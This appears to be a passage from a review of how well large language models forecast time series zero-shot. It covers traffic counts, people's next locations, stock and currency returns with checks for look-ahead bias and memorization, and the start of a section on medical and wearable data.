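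| Model | San Diego, MAE | San Diego, average percentage error | Beijing taxis entering, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 226.6 | 126% | 151.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 187.4 | 146% | 129.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 168.0 | 123% | 123.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 135.3 | 74% | 95.1 |
| GPT-4 | 103.3 | 62% | 57.1 |
| xTP-LLM | 29.7 | 9% | 31.9 |

Larger models did better, but even GPT-4 had 3.5 times xTP-LLM's error in San Diego. Guo and colleagues report that the Llama 2 models followed the traffic pattern poorly, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 captured some general trends but missed the finer changes. *FedLLM* (2026), which also forecasts traffic with an LLM, reports that in preliminary experiments the model occasionally produced flat or near-zero forecasts that didn't fit the trend.

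The San Diego test has no naive baseline, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was better than a simple rule. The usual seasonal naive forecast needs data from the same hours of the previous day, which a 12-hour history doesn't contain. A model given traffic data from midnight to noon has to get the shape of the afternoon from its training or from other information in the prompt.

xTP-LLM's prompt therefore includes the date, holidays, the weather and a description of the area. Guo and colleagues measured the value of each by fine-tuning the model with different prompts and testing it on Los Angeles and Bay Area sensors. With the counts alone, the MAE was 49.5. Adding the date reduced it to 30.9, whereas adding only the weather reduced it to 47.3. The full prompt, which also explained how traffic behaves and asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave 21.9.

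With that prompt, xTP-LLM beat all nine neural networks in the same test, including several graph networks. The best of those had an MAE of 26.8. xTP-LLM also gets input from only one sensor at a time, so missing information from neighbouring sensors can't be the main reason for GPT-4's large errors, at least on hourly data.

A text prompt can also mention an incident. When Guo and colleagues added an imaginary accident to the prompt, xTP-LLM lowered its forecast from 530 vehicles to 430. An imaginary sandstorm lowered it from 532 to 352. A decrease is plausible in both cases, but its size can't be checked against real traffic because neither event happened.

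#### Comparison with graph networks

Leng and colleagues compared GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 with seven graph networks on five-minute data, using one hour to predict the next. The table gives the MAE for three of the graph networks, the two LLMs and two systems that combine an LLM with a trained encoder. Every model in the table except GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 was trained on PEMS08, so only the first column shows how well those models do on the road network they were trained on.

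| Method | PEMS08 | PEMS03 | PEMS04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.89 | 27.06 | 40.42 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 23.41 | 25.15 | 37.79 |
| D²STGNN (graph network) | 8.89 | 63.17 | 30.92 |
| GWNET (graph network) | 9.26 | 55.51 | 27.06 |
| STGCN (graph network) | 10.30 | 57.43 | 39.08 |
| UrbanGPT (LLM with encoder) | 10.23 | 23.27 | 41.52 |
| TransLLM (LLM with encoder) | 7.26 | 18.92 | 28.69 |

On PEMS08, GPT-4o had 2.7 times the error of the best graph network. On a larger set of San Diego sensors, the ratio was 3.5 (40.54 against 11.46). The LLMs may have seen these public data in training, but errors this large suggest that any memorization helped little.

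GPT-4o was more competitive on electric-car charging in Shenzhen, where its MAE of 1.66 beat three of the seven graph networks, though the best reached 1.39. Leng and colleagues credit GPT-4o's rich and varied training data. A simpler explanation is that charging has weaker cycles, so the graph networks had less to learn in training. On a second charging dataset, GPT-4o did worse than all seven.

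### Transfer between road networks

In the PEMS03 and PEMS04 columns, only the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 are evidence about frozen LLMs. UrbanGPT, TransLLM and the graph networks were trained on PEMS08, so their scores show how well that training transfers to another road network.

GPT-4o beat all seven graph networks on PEMS03, where the best of them had about twice its error, but four of them beat it on PEMS04. Leng and colleagues suggest that this is because PEMS04 is more similar to PEMS08, the training network. The average flow is 231 vehicles on PEMS08, 226 on PEMS04 and 150 on PEMS03, which also has much higher peaks.

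The graph networks were also at a disadvantage. Several of them are designed for a fixed number of sensors, so Leng and colleagues selected 170 sensors from each new road network to match PEMS08. GWNET also learns which sensors influence one another, but these links describe the roads in PEMS08 and may be meaningless for 170 sensors elsewhere.

The test is also very small. It covers two hours of data, one for history and one for outcomes, so there is only one forecast per sensor. All 170 forecasts for a network cover the same hour of the same day. An unusual hour on PEMS03 could have produced much of the difference between the two columns.

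TransLLM had the lowest error on PEMS03 and came second to GWNET on PEMS04. Its design makes it hard to tell how much the LLM contributed:

1. A trained encoder combines each sensor's recent counts with those of nearby sensors and of sensors with similar traffic patterns.
2. The system inserts the encoder's output into a text prompt as vectors. A second trained component chooses the wording of the prompt for each case.
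3. The LLM, which Leng and colleagues also fine-tuned, processes the prompt.
4. A final layer computes the forecast from the LLM's output and from the encoder's output directly.

The last step lets information reach the forecast without passing through the LLM. Removing both the LLM and the prompt selector made forecasts clearly worse on two datasets, but the system had trained on those datasets, so this ablation doesn't show what the LLM adds on unfamiliar data.

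UrbanGPT, an earlier system with a trained time-series encoder, showed less benefit from its traffic training. It did somewhat better than GPT-4o on PEMS03 and slightly worse on PEMS04.

*Vision-LLMs for Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2025) reports similar transfer for its system, ST-Vision-LLM, although the "traffic" is phone calls, text messages and internet use. The systems were trained on calls in the Italian province of Trentino, then forecast messages and internet use there and in Milan. ST-Vision-LLM had the lowest error on all four targets. An older LLM-based system, ST-LLM, had higher error than GWNET on three of the four, so using an LLM does not by itself make a forecaster transfer well.

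#### Tests of current models

A search of recent papers found no test of a 2026 frontier LLM on real traffic counts. The closest substitute is the simulated road traffic in WhatIf-Bench. The errors of the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o are poor evidence of what current LLMs can do.

Recent work on zero-shot traffic forecasting has turned to time-series foundation models instead of LLMs. *GAS-PFN* (October 2026) compares its model with five of them, including Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2, but with no text-trained LLM. It runs each of the five once with only the latest 18 observations and once with a longer history added, then reports the result with the lower test error.

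The same comparison would be useful for LLMs. A week of five-minute counts has 2,016 values, which fit easily into a current model's context window. A prompt with that much history would include the daily cycle that the 2024 and 2025 prompts left out, and a seasonal naive forecast could use the same data.

### Predicting a person's next stop

Research on human mobility follows individuals, whereas traffic sensors count vehicles without recording who is in them. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) describes the field as the study of why, when and how people move between places. A common task is next-location prediction, in which a model uses a list of someone's past visits to predict the next place they will go. The answer is a label, as in classification, but there may be thousands of possible labels.

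Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, tried 23 LLMs on this task, of which 15 gave usable answers. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Type of data | People | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Check-ins on the app Foursquare | 4,390 | 13,960 |
| Tokyo | Check-ins on Foursquare | 935 | 21,394 |
| Ferrara, Italy | GPS tracks of cyclists (private) | 127 | 2,488 |

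The standard prompt lists 15 older visits and up to six recent ones. Each visit has an hour, a day of the week and a place code, which for Foursquare is a string of 24 letters and digits. The model must return the five most likely codes in order. It must also consider the time of the next visit, but the published example prompt doesn't include that time.

The highest top-five accuracy (how often the correct place was among the model's five guesses) was 36.2%, for GPT-4o in Tokyo with 30 older visits instead of 15. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's first guess was right about 20% of the time in each of the three cities. Solved examples in the prompt had mixed effects. In New York, one example raised GPT-4o's top-five accuracy from 30.9% to 31.7% but lowered Llama 3 70B Instruct's from 33.8% to 28.7%.

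#### Where the correct answers come from

In New York, every correct prediction was a place already listed in the prompt. The prompt gives places as codes, without names, categories or coordinates, so a model has no way to work out the code of a place it hasn't been shown. Of the correct predictions, 56% appeared among both the older and the recent visits, 31% only among the older ones, and 13% only among the recent ones. Without the older visits, GPT-4o's accuracy in New York fell from 30.9% to 11.1%.

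Most of the LLMs' explanations describe the same strategy, saying in effect that the person will probably return to a place visited before. A simple program could do this too, for example by listing the five most frequent places in the prompt and breaking ties in favour of recent visits. Beneduce and colleagues did not test such a program, so their results don't show whether the LLMs did anything more sophisticated.

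#### The contamination test

The New York and Tokyo datasets are public, so Beneduce and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to check whether the LLMs had memorised the data.

First, they included the private Ferrara data, which no LLM could have seen. GPT-4o's top-five accuracy there was 28.8%, close to its 30.9% in New York and 31.6% in Tokyo. Cyclists' stops in a small city differ from check-ins, so the similar accuracy is reassuring but not conclusive.

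Second, they gave the models a multiple-choice quiz. Each question showed one real row of the New York dataset, three altered copies of it, and the option "none of the provided options". The best model, GPT-3.5, chose the real row in nine of 50 questions, which is no better than guessing.

Third, they looked at the place codes the models had invented. These had the right format but matched no real place, whereas a model that had memorised the dataset might be expected to produce some real codes.

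The models' correct predictions were all places that appeared in the prompt. This is further evidence against memorisation, because models relying on memorised data should have correctly predicted at least a few places missing from the prompt.

#### The 640% improvement

Beneduce and colleagues describe their best result as an improvement of almost 640% over models designed for human mobility, but the baseline is very weak. They trained six neural networks on data from New York and tested them on data from Tokyo, then did the reverse. The best network, MobTCast, had a top-five accuracy of 4.2% in Tokyo and 4.9% in New York.

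These networks learn about particular places from training data, so one trained on New Yorkers' trips from offices to cafés has almost no useful knowledge of places in Tokyo. The LLM, however, can choose from the places in its prompt. The comparison is fair for someone who has no training data from the target city and must use one of these networks, but it reveals little about the LLMs' skill.

The percentage also mixes two cities, comparing GPT-4o's 36.2% in Tokyo with MobTCast's 4.9% in New York. This error matters much less than the choice of baseline, because GPT-4o's New York result, 34.8%, still gives an improvement of about 610%.

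### Comparison with models trained in the same city

In *AgentMove*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison between trained models and prompted LLMs. They trained six models separately in each of four cities and tested them alongside prompting methods that all used GPT-4o mini. The table gives top-five accuracy, and its "simple prompt" is the method of Beneduce and colleagues.

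| City | Best trained model | Simple prompt | AgentMove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 45.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| São Paulo | 39.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Moscow | 38.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% |
| Shanghai | 35.5% | 42.5% | 45.0% |

The advantage disappears, with the simple prompt slightly worse than the best trained model in three cities and better only in Shanghai. The phone-network data there covered about a week, and the trained models had less than three days of it to learn from. Still, coming this close without training on a city's data is a much stronger result for LLMs than any in the road-traffic tests. Feng and colleagues state that the Shanghai data became public only after all the LLMs had been trained, so memorisation can't explain the result there.

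AgentMove gives the LLM more help. It summarises the person's habits, such as favourite places and active hours, and converts coordinates into addresses so that the LLM can suggest districts and streets the person might explore. It also builds a graph of how other people move between places and looks up the neighbours of recent stops in it. The LLM then combines all this into a prediction.

AgentMove uses a graph of other people's movements, which can include the data used to train the rival models. This gives it information from the target city that the simple prompt lacks. In Shanghai, a basic prompt with only the graph added scored 46.5%, slightly more than the complete system.

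Each city had only 200 test cases. In Tokyo, AgentMove beat the best trained model by three cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a wider test across 12 cities, accuracy was generally higher in Tokyo, Paris and Sydney, and notably lower in Cape Town and Nairobi. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign of geographical bias in the LLMs' training text. Differences in the check-in data could also contribute, since a city with fewer or less regular check-ins would be harder to predict with any method.

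#### Adding a memory of past cases

In *Zero-Shot Human Mobility Forecasting via Large Language Model with Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains with ZHMF, a system built around a frozen Llama 3 8B. The LLM first predicts the type of activity, such as eating at a restaurant, then chooses a specific place from a list sorted by distance. The system also retrieves similar journeys and written notes on why earlier predictions failed.

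In New York, ZHMF's top prediction was correct 34.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for STAN, the most accurate trained network in the study. Two earlier prompting methods using the same LLM reached 6.6% and 7.7%, so most of ZHMF's accuracy comes from what the system adds to the LLM. Without the notes on past failures, accuracy fell to 28.7%.

All the people and places in this test also appear in the training records. ZHMF doesn't fine-tune the LLM on those records, but it can use them through its memory, so the result is evidence for retrieval rather than for a frozen LLM working from one person's history. The baselines also omit GETNext and STHGCN, which were among the strongest trained models in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

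Li and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they removed all the records of 30% of New York users and made predictions only for those people. ZHMF again beat the two prompting methods. The test left out trained networks, which need training data from each user. The memory could still contain other people's visits to the same places.

*MoveFM-R* (2025) tests transfer to a new city more directly. Its system combines an LLM with a model of human movement, trains on three cities and predicts visits in a fourth. In Chicago, Seattle and Washington, it was more accurate than DeepMove, an older network trained on the target city's full dataset. DeepMove is a modest baseline, since GETNext beat it on top-five accuracy in three of Feng and colleagues' four cities. But MoveFM-R remained accurate enough to be useful in a new city, unlike the networks that Beneduce and colleagues transferred between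 New York and Tokyo.

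## Finance

Researchers have used LLMs to predict returns from past prices and from news. ChatGPT did little better than guessing when given past prices. It did better with headlines, including some from after its training data ended, though trading costs would take much of the profit. Many other published results cover years that were in the models' training data, so they may partly reflect memory of what happened.

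### Predicting from past prices

Past prices contain little usable information about future prices, because traders who spot a reliable pattern buy or sell until it disappears. Even a good forecaster can therefore expect only a small advantage, and an advantage that small can easily arise by chance.

In *The Wall Street Neophyte*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a table of ten days of price data for a US stock and asked whether the closing price would rise or fall on the next trading day. A change above 0.55% counted as a rise, and a change below −0.5% counted as a fall. A second version of the prompt also included tweets about the stock. The results table shows the percentage of correct answers. DTML and SLOT are neural networks trained for this task, and logistic regression is a simple statistical classifier.

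| Method | Input | 2014–15 | 2017 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Prices | 52.2 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| DTML | Prices | 58.1 | 53.9 | 51.7 |
| ChatGPT | Prices | 51.7 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| ChatGPT | Prices and tweets | 50.4 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| SLOT | Prices and tweets | 58.7 | 55.9 | 54.8 |

With prices alone, ChatGPT was less accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets. It probably reached 55.4% accuracy on the 2017 data by favouring the more common answer, because its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was only 0.011. Adding tweets raised its accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the third, although Xie and colleagues say that tweets helped on all three.

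The study also tested step-by-step reasoning, which mostly gave worse results. But the prompt required ChatGPT to answer "Rise" or "Fall" before explaining, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's forecasts depended mostly on a stock's latest return, with a regression coefficient of 33.7, compared with 9.7 for the return before that and about 2 for the two before those. The latest return had no significant relation to the stock's next return, and the three earlier returns were negatively related to it. ChatGPT thus forecast that stocks that had recently done well would keep doing well, although in the data they tended, if anything, to do worse afterward. Users of Forcerank, a website where people ranked stocks by expected performance, also gave the latest return the most weight. ChatGPT may have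 learned this from human writing about markets.

### Predicting from headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 news instead of prices. The October 2025 version of their study works as follows:

1. Collect 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021.
2. Tell GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and say whether each headline is good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, or whether it is uncertain.
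3. Score the answers as 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for uncertain.
4. Each day, buy the stocks with positive scores and sell short those with negative scores. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.

One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had stopped trying to acquire its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial news-scoring service rated the headline positive for Humana. GPT-4 rated it negative, because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect a takeover premium.

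The prompt in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study contains no price history, so the study tests whether ChatGPT can classify text, not whether it can continue a series. They find it unsurprising that others got poor results with numerical data, because they consider ChatGPT better at text-based tasks.

#### The first reaction and the later drift

Share prices react to news almost at once, then often drift a little further in the same direction. The table shows these two movements separately for the combined portfolio of bought and shorted stocks, before trading costs.

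| | Days with a gain | Average daily return |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight news, first reaction | 93.3% | 3.06% |
| Overnight news, later drift | 58% | 0.34% |
| Daytime news, first reaction | 88.8% | 4.44% |
| Daytime news, later drift | 55% | 0.50% |

Investors could not have earned the first-reaction returns by reading the headlines, because they would have needed to hold the shares before the news came out. These returns show that GPT-4 generally interprets news as investors do. The 93.3% is a share of days, not of headlines. A daily portfolio averages over many stocks, so it can gain even if GPT-4 misjudged many of them.

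Only the drift is a forecast that an investor could use. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 2.97 for overnight news. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of returns, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk. For comparison, *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) gives a ratio of 0.30 for the whole stock market.

GPT-4 also did better than the alternatives. GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, while the earlier models GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT had negative ratios. The commercial news score added no significant information about the drift once the regression included GPT-4's score. Lopez-Lira and Tang also trained classifiers on actual returns, using an OpenAI model's numerical representations of the headlines. These classifiers reached Sharpe ratios of 2.53 on overnight news and 1.71 on daytime news, where they had fewer training examples. GPT-4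 reached 2.63 on daytime news without this training.

#### Trading costs

The strategy replaces nearly its whole portfolio every day, with a daily turnover of about 190%. If each round trip of buying and selling costs 0.10%, trading takes about 0.19% a day out of the 0.34% return. At 0.20%, it takes 0.38%, which is more than the strategy earns. The cumulative returns over the whole period agree with this arithmetic:

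| Cost per round trip | Cumulative return |
|---|---|
| None | About 700% |
| 0.05% | Over 300% |
| 0.10% | Over 100% |
| 0.20% | Unprofitable |

Compared with full daily trading, adjusting only a quarter of the portfolio each day cut turnover to 46%, but it raised the Sharpe ratio only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34, at a trading cost of 0.10%.

Most of the profits also came from short positions, which contributed 0.26% a day, compared with 0.08% from the purchased stocks. Short sellers usually pay a fee to borrow shares, but the flat charges in the table cover only commissions and the effect of the trades on prices. The drift was also over five times as strong in small companies, whose shares are harder to trade in quantity. Without the smallest companies and shares priced at $5 or less, the strategy still returned over 300% before costs.

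#### The declining returns

The Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of LLMs made prices react to news more fully. Growing use can't explain the first drop, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The 2021 figure covers just three months and may have been unusually high.

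The strong start may also have occurred because some text from after September 2021 entered GPT-4's training data. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better relative to GPT-3.5 later in the sample, which is the opposite of what such a leak would cause.

### Look-ahead bias

Suppose that in 2025 an analyst gives an LLM economic data up to December 2020 and asks it to forecast the US stock market for 2021. The S&P 500 rose by about 27% that year, and the model's training data probably included many articles that mention the rise. If the model predicts a strong year, the analyst can't tell whether the prediction came from the economic data or from those articles. Economists call this form of contamination look-ahead bias, which means that a forecast uses information from after the date it is supposedly made.

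In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's memory directly by asking it for past values. It recalled many values from before its training cutoff exactly. Its error on S&P 500 closing levels was below 1% for the training period and much larger afterwards, as Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) note in *MemGuard-Alpha*. GPT-4o could also recall the dates of *Wall Street Journal* headlines.

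When told to ignore anything after a historical cutoff, the model still gave answers as accurate as recall. Hiding names and dates also failed, because the model could infer the company and period from small clues in the text. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites separate research in which a cutoff stated in the prompt only partly suppressed later facts.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot establish an LLM's forecasting skill for dates covered by its training data, because any answer could come from either skill or memory. They add that a model's failure to recall a value on request does not rule out memorization, because the model may have stored information that the question didn't elicit.

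Some studies address look-ahead bias with an argument instead of a test. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* reports that an investor who used ChatGPT's reading of the news to move money in and out of the market would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. It defends this result partly by arguing that GPT-3.5 learned the meaning of language, which changes little over time, and that nobody tuned the model on future returns. But the model could have learned those returns from ordinary news text, without any tuning.

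### Measuring what a model remembers

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, December 2025, revised June 2026) presents a test that compares a model's forecasts with its memory of the same events. The paper applies the test to Llama-3.3-70B, which has a training cutoff of December 2023.

The test starts with a question that gives only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. The model must say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". Gao and colleagues read off the probability of each answer and add two of them:

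LAP = P(up) + P(down).

Lookahead propensity (LAP) is close to 1 if the model names a direction and close to 0 if it answers "unknown". Because the question contains no news, any knowledge in the answer must come from training.

On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, Llama assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Because Llama predicted the rise without the loan headline, a correct prediction with the headline is little evidence that it can interpret news.

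#### What happens at the cutoff

For stock news from 2012 to 2023, LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23% of company-days, and its yearly average peaked at 0.88 in 2020. For 7,806 questions about 2024, after the cutoff, the highest LAP was below 0.0001.

A high LAP means that the model gives a confident answer, which may still be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether the memorized direction, P(up) − P(down), predicted actual returns, and found that it did so only weakly. When LAP was above its median, an increase in this measure from 0 to 1 was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. Daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so reliable memorization would have produced a much larger difference. Llama had memorized some dramatic days, such as Kodak's, but many of its other confident answers must have been little better than guesses.

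#### Whether memory enters the forecast

The next step was to see whether headline forecasts worked better where LAP was high. Llama scored each headline s as 1, 0 or −1, much as GPT-4 had done. Leaving out terms that don't involve s, the fitted relation for the next day's return, in percentage points, was

return = 0.141 s + 0.162 s × LAP.

A positive headline predicted an extra return of 0.141 points when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points when it was 1. The difference was statistically significant, and Gao and colleagues take it as evidence that memory improved the forecasts.

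Market turbulence could also explain the result. LAP was highest in 2020, when prices moved unusually far. Headlines may have predicted larger movements in such periods even for a reader with no memory of those periods. The regression adjusts for average differences between dates, but not for differences in how strongly prices respond to news.

The second term was no longer significant after the cutoff. Gao and colleagues see this as confirmation, but LAP was then almost exactly zero everywhere. It varied so little that the regression could hardly have detected an effect of LAP in 2024, whatever caused the earlier one. The drop in LAP itself is much stronger evidence that the question measures memory.

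#### Detecting memorised text

Membership inference uses a model's token probabilities to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. Roy and colleagues built a filter with it to remove contaminated trading signals, but found that the filter didn't work.

The test covered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a fixed date, the raw scores seemed good at identifying which models had that date in their training data, but they mainly reflected differences between model families. After adjusting for each model's usual score, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

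The first version of Roy and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filtered strategy. They withdrew that figure in the second version because they had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own, and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days. The date error alone inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. After both corrections, no version of the filter beat the unfiltered strategy, and dropping the weakest model worked better.

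#### Removing later knowledge

It would be more useful to make the model forget. Training a new LLM only on text from before a chosen date does this cleanly, but is very expensive for a large model. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose adjusting a large model's output with two small ones. One small model is trained on the information to forget and the other on information to keep. The method multiplies each of the large model's token probabilities by

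(probability without the later knowledge / probability with it)^α,

where α sets the strength of the correction, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1. The small model with later knowledge gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the small model without it gives 0.5 to each. With α = 1, "up" becomes 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.56 and "down" becomes 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.25. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, so "up" is still more likely, but its probability is lower than the large model's original 0.9.

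In tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the method significantly reduced recall of company takeovers and changed which airline shares the model picked. This shows that it can suppress chosen facts. For a historical trading test, it would also have to remove every later fact that might help the model, including ones the researcher hasn't thought of.

### Four checks on exchange-rate forecasts

Economists have long struggled to predict exchange rates from economic data, and a forecast of no change often does better. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) reports some success with GPT-4o. The study used 174,820 economic announcements about ten major currencies, from January 1996 to October 2024. Each prompt gave the type of announcement, the new figure, the previous figure and economists' forecast, but no date. GPT-4o then predicted whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency.

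Izadyar then scored each currency by subtracting its share of negative announcements from its share of positive ones over periods of one to 60 months. Each month, the strategy bought the two currencies with the highest scores and sold the two with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio exceeded 0.7 for some of the longer periods, and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results.

Because nearly all the data predate GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, Izadyar made four checks for look-ahead bias:

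1. **Guessing the year.** GPT-4o tried to date each announcement from its figures. When it named a year, it was right 5.7% of the time on average. With 29 possible years, random guessing would give about 3.4%, so it had little idea of the date.
2. **Comparing cutoffs.** GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, two years before GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o was using memories from those two years, the models' scores should have started to diverge. They remained closely correlated. Izadyar also found no significant change in the gap between their average scores, but this says little, since hindsight could improve the forecasts without changing the average.
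3. **Recalling correlations.** GPT-4o estimated how inflation and unemployment had correlated with the next month's currency returns. Its answers varied widely and did not centre on the true values.
4. **Trading on memory alone.** GPT-4o stated whether each currency had risen or fallen in each past month, and Izadyar built a portfolio from the answers. It had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 up to October 2023, so GPT-4o did remember some currency movements. After the cutoff, the portfolio's gains stopped.

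The strategy passed all four checks. The fourth is the most informative because Izadyar found real memory and compared it with the strategy. The strategy's returns were negatively related to the memory portfolio's, and its advantage remained after Izadyar adjusted for that portfolio.

The profit therefore seems unlikely to come from recall of monthly movements. But GPT-4o's training text also included decades of research on which economic news moves currencies. An analyst in 1996 could not have read research published in 2009, and none of the checks rules out this kind of hindsight. They also don't measure the strategy's return in the 12 months of data after GPT-4o's cutoff, though a single year would be too short to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 0.7.

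### Results from after the cutoff

The best evidence from after a model's training cutoff comes from tests on news headlines. Lopez-Lira and Tang's test covers 32 months, and Gao and colleagues tested Llama on 7,568 Bloomberg headlines from 2024. In the Llama test, a one-step improvement in the headline score predicted a next-day return 0.44 percentage points higher, compared with 0.21 points in the years covered by Llama's training data. The effect roughly doubled after the cutoff, when it should have shrunk if the forecasts had come mainly from memory.

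This result also gives some reason to doubt that investors' use of LLMs is eliminating the signal. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy was weakest in early 2024, but Llama's headline scores predicted returns strongly over that full year. The two studies use different news sources, companies and holding periods, and Gao and colleagues don't report a profit after trading costs, so the comparison can't settle whether the opportunity for profit is shrinking.

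Forecasts of company investment held up less well after the cutoff. Llama read the start of transcripts of calls between managers and investors, then predicted whether the company would invest more. A one-step increase in its score was associated with a ratio of investment to assets that was 0.55 percentage points higher in the years before the cutoff and 0.23 points higher afterwards, though the later result was still statistically significant. Part of the drop may come from a change in method. Gao and colleagues had only three quarters of new data, so they had to compare companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

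There is no comparable success with past prices. LLMTime's leakage check included 30 days of one share price after GPT-3's cutoff, far too little to show that the model could predict the market.

Evidence on complete trading strategies is less favourable. Roy and colleagues describe FINSABER, a framework used to test LLM strategies over 20 years while controlling for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias. Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. Under these controls, the LLM strategies no longer outperformed. Roy and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which a DeepSeek model's returns were about 22 percentage points lower after its cutoff.

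One study, however, suggests that look-ahead bias may be modest when language models predict next-day returns from news. Roy and colleagues report that He and colleagues trained models for this task only on text from before each test date, and that the Sharpe ratios were comparable to those of a much larger, conventionally trained model. It is also much harder to remember what a share price did on one ordinary day than to remember that the market did well in 2021.

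A live test collects a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known, so those outcomes cannot be in its training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* tests models this way on US economic indicators, collecting their estimates before the official figures are published. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI agent's assessments predict share returns.

Live trading tests take a long time to produce clear results because daily returns are noisy. Roy and colleagues estimated that they would need about 862 trading days, or nearly three and a half years, to reliably detect the difference they had observed between strategies. The developer may replace the model several times in that period.

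## Healthcare

Frozen LLMs have mostly done poorly on medical and wearable data. In an early test on heart rhythms, an LLM did no better than guessing, and in a 2026 benchmark LLMs still scored very low on electrocardiograms. Blood glucose is the main exception. Given only past readings, Claude Opus 5, which could write and run code, forecast glucose about as well as time-series foundation models (TSFMs). It did slightly better than Chronos-2 when both also had records of meals and activity.

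Many medical systems that contain an LLM are not zero-shot in this sense. *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, a review by Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers often add trained signal encoders or fine-tune the LLM on medical data. The review warns that most medical datasets are small, unbalanced and drawn from few hospitals or devices, so a model trained on them may learn the quirks of a device instead of signs of disease. A frozen LLM avoids this problem, but it can make unsupported statements and give different answers to similar questions.

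### Heartbeats, activity and calories

Liu, McDuff and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners*, tested a 24-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on nine health tasks. One was detecting atrial fibrillation, which makes the heartbeat irregular. They prompted the model to "classify the given interbeat interval sequence in ms" as either atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm, then listed 32 intervals between heartbeats, starting with 896, 1192, 592, 1024, 1072 and 808. The intervals average about 920 milliseconds, or 65 beats a minute, which is a normal rate, but they vary widely, from 560 to 1,272 milliseconds, which suggests atrial fibrillation.

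Liu and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the LLM frozen but trains a vector of 4,096 numbers that goes into every prompt for a task. The table compares the zero-shot scores with those after tuning on 25 examples (25 per label in the classification tasks). The last column shows the scores of a small neural network trained on the same examples.

| Task | Input | Zero-shot | Prompt-tuned | Small network |
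|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Heartbeat intervals | 50% | 89% | 75% |
| Slow heart rate | Heartbeat intervals | 40% | 92% | 86% |
| Fast heart rate | Heartbeat intervals | 53% | 88% | 61% |
| Walking or running | A few seconds of accelerometer data | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Stress | One day of Fitbit totals | 60% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Depression questionnaire | Four-week Fitbit averages | 48% | 69% | 53% |
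| Calories burned (MAE) | Activity, duration and weight | 139 | 48 | 89 |

Only the first four tasks use a real series. The calorie task is a formula with invented inputs.

The test sets were balanced, so 50% accuracy on atrial fibrillation is equal to chance. Including three solved examples in the prompt, without any tuning, did not help. Accuracy was 49%, and the model gave no usable output for about half of the heart and activity cases.

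Tuning clearly helped, and the text in the prompt seems to have contributed. When Liu and colleagues tuned on the numbers without saying what they were, accuracy on atrial fibrillation was 75.6%, almost the same as the small network's, instead of 89%. This is some evidence that the LLM used what it had learned from text.

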